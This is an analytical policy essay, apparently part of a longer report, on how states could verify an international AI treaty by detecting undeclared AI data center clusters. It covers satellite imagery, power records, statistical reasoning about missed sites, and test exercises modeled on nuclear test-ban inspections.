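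In Daley's view, better tools do not clearly help. Software that can catch a forbidden run from logs and power data could also work out a laboratory's research schedule from the same records, and a state has to worry about what future software will extract from data it hands over today. So states share less, which leaves more doubt. Opponents of the treaty at home use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of spying. Daley would slow this cycle by making the monitoring "filterable", so that the inspected state can verify what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile government.

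Harack, Trager and colleagues are more hopeful in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some agreements, but they expect that states could verify rules on data center computing after about five years of serious effort. Their scheme needs special-purpose verification hardware in the data centers, plus a separate facility that both sides trust to run checks without revealing the underlying data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or firms to expose their secrets. If so, the gain is mainly at declared clusters, where the equipment would be installed. A hidden cluster would have none of it, and a challenge inspection there would still require letting outside inspectors into a building the state may have legitimate reasons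 to protect.

### How much doubt to accept

Panda and McKeon advise against designing verification around the worst case. They write that the more a technology could do, the harder governments find it to dismiss extreme scenarios, and that uncertainty about a rival then pushes them into costly responses. Daley gives an example from nuclear testing. A bomb exploded inside a large underground cavity sends out a weaker seismic signal, and opponents of a complete test ban used this to argue that no monitoring system would ever be good enough. But a cheater would also have needed the right geology, and would have had to dig the cavity unnoticed and contain the explosion. Opponents of an AI agreement could make the same argument about underwater data centers or clusters in old mines.

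One objection is that a few hidden warheads would hardly change the balance between states with thousands, while one missed cluster might be decisive. Coe and Vaynman's theory partly supports this, since it predicts that a limit of zero weapons would need closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred. Some AI work also leaves almost no trace. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites an estimate that around half of the new algorithms in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. It identifies no method that could reliably find clusters that small.

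The same paper gives reasons to worry less. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so a secret team would need a larger and more visible cluster to find out which ones still work. The paper informally guesses that a ban backed by criminal penalties would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. That seems plausible for companies and universities, which mostly obey the law, but much less plausible for a government's own secret project.

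Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that states can train models across many small sites and that algorithms will improve quickly, because they want checks that still work if things turn out that way. Designing checks for a capable cheater doesn't require assuming that every rival is one, or rejecting every imperfect agreement.

If a short lead in AI can become permanent, missing even one cluster would be a disaster. Daley doubts that his own proposal would survive in that case, since the leading state would have little reason to accept monitoring that erodes its lead. States that believe leads can become permanent are therefore unlikely to reach an agreement. If leads are temporary, a state can tolerate some risk of missing a cluster, provided it finds out soon enough to catch up.

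## What do civilian successes allow us to conclude about treaty verification?

A government that accepts some risk of missing a cluster needs to know how large that risk is. Nobody has published an estimate of a state's chance of finding a hidden AI cluster, so people tend to infer it from the clusters civilians have found. Writers seldom spell out the steps in this inference, and one step is missing.

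### The inference, premise by premise

The argument that states can do at least what civilians do runs roughly like this:

1. A state can obtain everything civilian analysts use, such as images, permits, news and company statements.
2. A state's analysts can use that material at least as well.
3. Civilians find most large AI clusters.
4. So a state would find most large clusters that a treaty partner failed to declare.

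As before, *p* and *q* are the civilians' chances of detecting an open and a concealing builder, and *s* is a state's chance of detecting a concealing one. Let *r* be a state's chance of detecting an open one. If a state has the civilians' material and can use it as well as they do, then for any given site and search time, *r* ≥ *p* and *s* ≥ *q*. But the conclusion needs *s* to be about as large as *p*, and nothing in the list shows that it is. If hiding works at all, *q* is smaller than *p*, and *s* could be anywhere from *q* to 1.

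An agency with the images, Huawei's server documents and the local completion filing could certainly reproduce Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger. But if Huawei had built the same halls far from any data center hub, under another company's name and with the cooling indoors, Epoch AI's analysts might never have found them. The agency would still do at least as well as the analysts, but that wouldn't guarantee that it found the site.

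Drawing conclusions about treaty verification from civilian successes requires assuming that hiding a site does little to reduce the chance of finding it. Epoch AI's point about outdoor cooling is a good argument for this assumption for a gigawatt campus, but a weak one for a 10 MW building that could pass for a factory.

The inference from civilian successes is stronger for sites that exist before an agreement. In the notes to its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* expects large AI data centers to be easy to verify because intelligence agencies "are likely to already know where these are". That seems right, since the builders had no treaty to evade. A state also can't withdraw old newspapers or satellite images that companies have already sold, so it could hardly leave a well-known campus off its first declaration.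 *How to Catch a GPU* adds that if governments track every new chip into a monitored facility, they need to search for hidden capacity only when the agreement starts. Much of that search would cover sites that companies built openly. The exception is a state that anticipated the treaty and began hiding chips a year or two earlier.

The fact that civilians have not exposed a secret AI cluster also doesn't mean that states couldn't. States are at least as likely as civilians to find a hidden site, but civilian results put no upper limit on a state's chance.

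### A search that finds nothing

The inputs in this example and the next two are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that a rival has a hidden cluster. It searches and finds nothing. If *d* is the chance that the search would find a cluster that was really there, the chance that one exists anyway is

0.2(1 − *d*) / (0.2(1 − *d*) + 0.8)

The numerator is the chance that a cluster exists and the search missed it. The denominator adds the 80% chance that there was nothing to find. If 20 of 100 rivals are cheating, a search with a 90% detection probability catches 18 and misses two, so 82 rivals look clean and two of those (2.4%) are cheating. A search with a 10% detection probability catches two and misses 18, so 98 rivals look clean and 18 of those (18.4%) are cheating.

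| Suspicion before the search | Left if *d* = 10% | Left if *d* = 50% | Left if *d* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 18.4% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 33.3% | 9.1% |

A government would be misled if it used civilians' success rate against open builders as *d*, the probability of detecting a hidden site. Suppose that success rate is 90% but the real chance of detecting a hidden site is 10%. If a search finds nothing, the government will believe the risk has fallen from 20% to 2.4%, when it is still about 18%. Getting the risk down to 1% would require a *d* of about 96%.

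Repeating a search helps less than one might hope. Suppose the government thinks its method is equally likely to have a 90% or a 10% chance of seeing through this rival's disguise. After ten clean searches, treating them as independent attempts with a 50% chance each would put the remaining risk at 0.02%. The correct figure is 4.2%, because a poor method would also produce a long run of clean results. Even 4.2% is optimistic, since it assumes that each search with a poor method has an independent 10% chance of success. If the builder has put the cooling indoors, the searches aren't independent, because every picture will show the same blank roof.

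The 20% chance of cheating would not stay fixed either, because a state that expects to be caught is less likely to cheat. If a rival would cheat 5% of the time against the good method and 30% of the time against the poor one, the chance that it is cheating after a search finds nothing would be 0.5% with the good method and 28% with the poor one. A weak search therefore misses more cheating and also encourages it, and a government that overrates its own search will probably underestimate how much it tempts rivals to cheat.

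### Counting the sites that two lists miss

The two-catch method ecologists use to count animals can also estimate how many sites are on neither of two independent lists. Suppose one list has 60 sites, another has 50, and 40 sites are on both. The longer list contains 40 of the shorter list's 50 sites, or 80%. If the shorter list is a fair sample of all sites, the longer one contains 80% of all sites, so the total is 60 / 0.8 = 75. The two lists together contain 70 different sites, which leaves an estimated five on neither list.

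The assumption of a fair sample is demanding. Suppose that there are really 150 sites and that half of them issued press releases. Both groups work from press releases, and they find 60 and 50 of those 75 sites, with 40 in common. The method then estimates a total of 75 sites (60 × 50 / 40), which is only the number that issued press releases. The search appears almost finished, although the groups have found just 70 of the 150 sites.

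Hidden sites are the extreme case, since the estimate would be 75 whether the country had no hidden sites or 100. Lists from unrelated sources, such as one from news and another from images alone, would be better. But a state that hides a site will both suppress the press release and disguise the roof, so even those lists would tend to miss the same sites.

Without an independent second list, analysts have to assume what share of cases investigators detect, as Epoch AI did to scale up its total of chips smuggled to China from public allegations. Epoch AI describes that total as neither a ceiling nor a floor, since most of the allegations are unproven in court and some of the chips may never have reached China. Assuming a detection share is reasonable for smuggling, where analysts can borrow rates from other crimes, but for hidden AI clusters that share is what is in dispute.

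*How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026) used public sources to group known American data centers into hexagonal map cells. It classified 40 cells as containing hyperscale facilities, the very large kind that cloud companies build, and estimated their combined load at about 4.5 to 5 GW. The study calls this a conservative lower bound that reflects publicly observable facilities, not a census. A government could safely treat a civilian list of another country's clusters as a lower bound too.

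### Twenty suspects

Suppose a search covers 1,000 ordinary facilities and wrongly flags 2% of them, producing 20 suspects. If the country also has one hidden cluster and the search has a 90% chance of flagging it, the expected number of suspects rises to 20.9. The number of false alarms would vary by four or five from one search to the next by chance, so a government couldn't tell from the total whether there was a cluster. Even if it knew there was one, each suspect would have only about a 4% chance of being the cluster.

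Inspecting all 20 suspects would use up the draft treaty's allowance of challenge inspections for a year. Applying a different test first could shorten the list. *How to Catch a GPU* treats satellite images and electricity records as independent, so combining them rules out more buildings than either does alone. If one in ten of the wrongly flagged buildings also drew steady power around the clock, two suspects would remain.

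The two tests are probably not independent, though. The buildings most likely to be mistaken for clusters in an image search are those with a lot of cooling equipment, and a cold-storage warehouse has both the cooling and the flat electrical load. The second test would then remove far fewer than nine in ten candidates. It could also wrongly rule out the real cluster, because a builder who generates power on site would not appear in the utility's records. Geophysical sensors could help with the last few candidates, but the paper describes them as a tool for confirming a site, not finding one.

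A 2% error rate would be hard to achieve if many of the ordinary facilities were data centers. Scher and Thiergart think analysts probably can't distinguish AI data centers from other kinds in satellite images, so a search for AI clusters might flag most of the others too. When companies build openly, Epoch AI resolves this by looking for a permit or company statement that settles whether a site is for AI. The civilian successes are therefore little evidence of how often a search would wrongly flag ordinary facilities without such documents.

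### What the record supports

| Conclusion | Does the civilian record support it? |
|---|---|
| Outsiders can find large sites whose builders are open | Yes, though nobody has measured what share |
| Outsiders can estimate a known site's power cheaply | Yes, usually to within a factor of 1.4 |
| Outsiders can catch a declaration that is badly wrong | Yes |
| Outsiders can catch a declaration that is slightly wrong | No |
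| A particular state has no hidden cluster | No |
| States would find hidden clusters as often as civilians find open ones | No |
| States would miss hidden clusters because civilians would | No |

Monitoring a campus with commercial images is cheap compared with building one. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, so ten images of a five-square-kilometre campus would cost between $750 and perhaps $20,000, while the campus itself costs billions.

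Epoch AI's estimates were almost perfect in the two cases where it obtained a site's true cooling capacity. Where it had some other reference, such as a power figure based on the number of chips, its model gave between 77% and 118% of the reference value. But Epoch AI tuned the model on those reference cases, after larger errors at first, so this range only shows how well the model fits the data used to tune it. The manufacturers' specifications would allow errors of up to a factor of two in either direction. The safer figure is the factor of 1.4 from Epoch AI's further analysis, which it expects to hold about 80% of the time.

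We can estimate roughly how useful that accuracy would be for checking declarations. If the errors follow a bell curve on a ratio scale, so that overestimating by half is as likely as underestimating by a third, an inspector who wants to challenge honest states only 5% of the time would have to ignore any estimate below about 1.5 times the declared power. A state that declared half of its real power would then be challenged 84% of the time. If a state had only 20% more power than it declared, the inspector would challenge it 17% of the time. At a site declared as 100 MW, those extra 20 MW could run about 17,000 H100s, while the strictest proposal would monitor any cluster of more than 16.

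Images can therefore reveal large lies about declared sites, but detecting small ones requires monitoring inside the building. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the design of a declared data center for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips. They expect images and open sources to work best when combined with inspections of suspect sites, and expect a hidden site with strong operational security to be hard to detect with them.

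### Searching with images alone

The gap between finding open sites and finding hidden ones can be measured, at least in part, but hardly anyone has tried. When the Federation of American Scientists published its study of Ajman and Memphis, it noted that there was no public baseline assessment of what satellite images can and can't do for tracking data centers. Its two case studies at known addresses were a start, but they can't provide a detection rate.

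The simplest test is to have analysts search for AI clusters using only satellite images. A referee would choose the region and bar the analysts from using news, permits or company statements. The referee would then compare their final list with an answer key from another source, such as a utility's records of large customers. This would give a detection rate and a false alarm rate for imagery, the part of the civilian method that a builder finds hardest to block. The test would still overstate how well analysts could find hidden clusters, because the builders in the region would not have tried to disguise their sites from satellites.

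Military targets provide a precedent. *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites Using Spatial Fusion* (2020) builds on an earlier study by Marcum and colleagues, who searched about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for air defence missile sites. Their software cut the area people had to check 660-fold, to about 135 square kilometres. Reviewing the roughly 2,100 candidate locations took 42 minutes on average, 81 times faster than ordinary visual search. For the 2020 study, the researchers trained their detectors only on sites outside the search area, so the region was new to the software.

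If the rest of China produced candidates at the same rate, reviewing the whole country would take about 75 hours. The reviewers' time would then cost very little, and the images would be the main expense. But missile sites have launch pads and launch vehicles, and few civilian buildings have anything similar. A search for AI clusters would turn up many more lookalikes per square kilometre, and each would take more than a second or so to judge.

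Researchers have worked on the same problem for data centers for at least a decade. Buskirk trained classifiers on 79 Landsat 8 satellite scenes for a 2016 master's thesis, *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*. The only published accuracy figure for modern sites seems to be for Joshua Clymer's classifier, which missed only sites below 10 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* relies on this result and acknowledges that it is a single analysis. That is enough to show that detection at that scale is possible, but the paper reports no false alarm rate for the classifier. A perfect score on a small sample also leaves a lot of room for misses, since a classifier that found 20 out of 20 sites could still have a true miss rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

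A cheaper version would use old images, so nobody would have to build or hide anything. The Ajman site looked like any other building site in an image taken five months before its developer announced it. A referee could mix early images of, say, 30 sites that became data centers with images of several hundred warehouses, factories and housing estates at the same stage of construction, and ask analysts to pick out the data centers. The result would show how much warning analysts can get from images before the cooling equipment arrives.

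### Planting sites

A harder test is to hide something and send people to find it. The best precedent is an exercise by the organisation preparing to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a 1996 agreement that is still not in force. *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby, 2015) describes the exercise from a technical observer's perspective.

In November 2014, inspectors went to Jordan to investigate a fictional state called Maridia, which a fictional neighbour had accused of testing a bomb underground. Experts from seven countries, including China, Russia and the United States, had written the scenario after considering 150 possible locations. Only a control team knew the answer. To make the evidence realistic, the designers set off three chemical explosions to produce seismic signals and injected radioactive gases into some samples before the laboratory analysed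 them.

The 40 inspectors had to search 1,000 square kilometres, the most the treaty allows, and used 15 of the 17 techniques it permits. They started with satellite images, overflights and seismic sensors, and marked 29 areas of interest. Within ten days they were concentrating on two, a hillside with a locked door and an old quarry with a pipe and wires sticking out of the ground. Maridia's team promptly declared the quarry off limits for security reasons. The inspectors negotiated, drilled, and found xenon and argon in gas from the quarry's soil. Maridia blamed earthquakes and a medical isotope plant, but experts took the gases as a sign of a nuclear explosion at the quarry.

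The exercise cost about $20 million, including in-kind contributions. In the CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*, John Walker, who led the evaluation, judged it a success "on its own terms" and an improvement on a 2008 exercise in Kazakhstan. Experts told Mackby that some inspectors had missed obvious signs, that equipment had broken down, and that the team should have taken more samples.

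The exercise is a good model for only part of the problem. It showed that inspectors could narrow a large area to one quarry while an uncooperative host delayed them, and it exposed faults that a paper study would have missed. But the inspectors began with a seismic signal that told them which area to search, much as a tip might name a county. They also knew that the designers had probably hidden something, so the exercise could not measure how often they would accuse an innocent state. The control team intervened to keep the inspection within the scenario. One success in one trial is compatible with almost any detection probability.

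An exercise for AI clusters would need several hidden sites and some regions with none. The sites could use electric heaters instead of AI chips, because neither satellite images nor electricity meter readings can distinguish the two. Engineers already use banks of heaters to test the cooling in new data centers. Epoch AI estimates that construction costs about $12 billion per gigawatt, excluding the computers, so a 10 MW decoy would cost roughly $120 million.

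To show with 95% confidence that a search finds at least 90% of such sites, the searchers would have to find 29 out of 29, at a cost of about $3.5 billion. A government could afford that, and companies spend far more on real clusters, but a legislature seems unlikely to pay for 29 fake data centers. Building a handful of sites would still be useful if the search failed, because missing three out of five would rule out a 95% detection rate.

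Developers already keep many projects secret, so they could supply hidden sites for a test with little extra effort. If several developers gave a referee a sealed list of their unannounced projects, analysts could try to find them from images, permits and local gossip, and the referee would know which ones the analysts had missed. Commercial secrecy is weaker than what a state could impose, but this would be the first detection rate for builders who were trying to keep quiet.

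### Scoring old estimates

Epoch AI has published dated estimates for dozens of sites, and many of them can eventually be checked against the facts. Anyone can then see whether its 90% intervals contain the true value about nine times in ten. For example, new images can soon show whether the fourth AI building at Horinger opens in December 2026, as Epoch AI projected. A fair test would use only sites that Epoch AI did not use to tune its model.

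Discovery needs a different score. An analyst would save today's list, wait two or three years, and count the large sites that were missing from it but already under construction when it was saved. Both scores have the same bias as the database, because the facts become public mainly where builders are willing to reveal them.

The first declarations under a treaty would be the largest list of clusters anyone has had for checking what they had detected. Every state would declare its large clusters, and the other parties could compare those declarations with their own earlier lists. An agency that had known about 95% of the declared sites beforehand would have a measurement of *r*, its chance of detecting a cluster that is built openly. It would learn much less about *s*, because a cheating state would leave its hidden site out of its declaration.

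Rivals can also help each other calibrate their monitoring methods before there is a treaty. In the Joint Verification Experiments of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured the yield of a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. American and Chinese analysts might similarly estimate the power use of each other's data centers from outside, and each side would then disclose its meter readings. This would test how well they can characterise known sites, and it would reveal little because the addresses are public.

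### Comparing lists with an agency's

Intelligence agencies could settle part of the question without releasing any pictures. An agency would compare its own list of AI clusters in a country with the civilian list from the same date. In the earlier example, if the agency held the list of 50, the civilians would have found 40 of its sites, or 80%. A reviewer could also calculate this share for only the sites whose builders had tried to hide them. The difference between the two shares would be the first direct evidence of how much hiding reduces civilian detection.

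The comparison would also test the assumption that states do at least what civilians do. In the example, 20 sites on the civilian list are missing from the agency's. Some might be civilian mistakes, and others might be sites that nobody at the agency thought worth recording. Either way, the assumption would describe what the agency could do if it tried, rather than what it had done. This is a real possibility, since a former senior official has complained that American agencies treat open sources as a supplement.

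Publishing three totals would reveal no locations, but it would show how good the agency is at finding clusters. Because a high score might deter cheating and a low one might encourage it, an agency left to itself would publish only good results. A reviewer with security clearance could prevent this by committing, before seeing the lists, to publish the totals whatever the result.

Old cases are less sensitive, and the Chinese silo fields would be a good place to start. Civilians published them on known dates, and China can't hide them again. If American agencies released the date they first located each field, outsiders could tell whether the agencies were months ahead of two researchers with commercial images or learned about the fields from those researchers.
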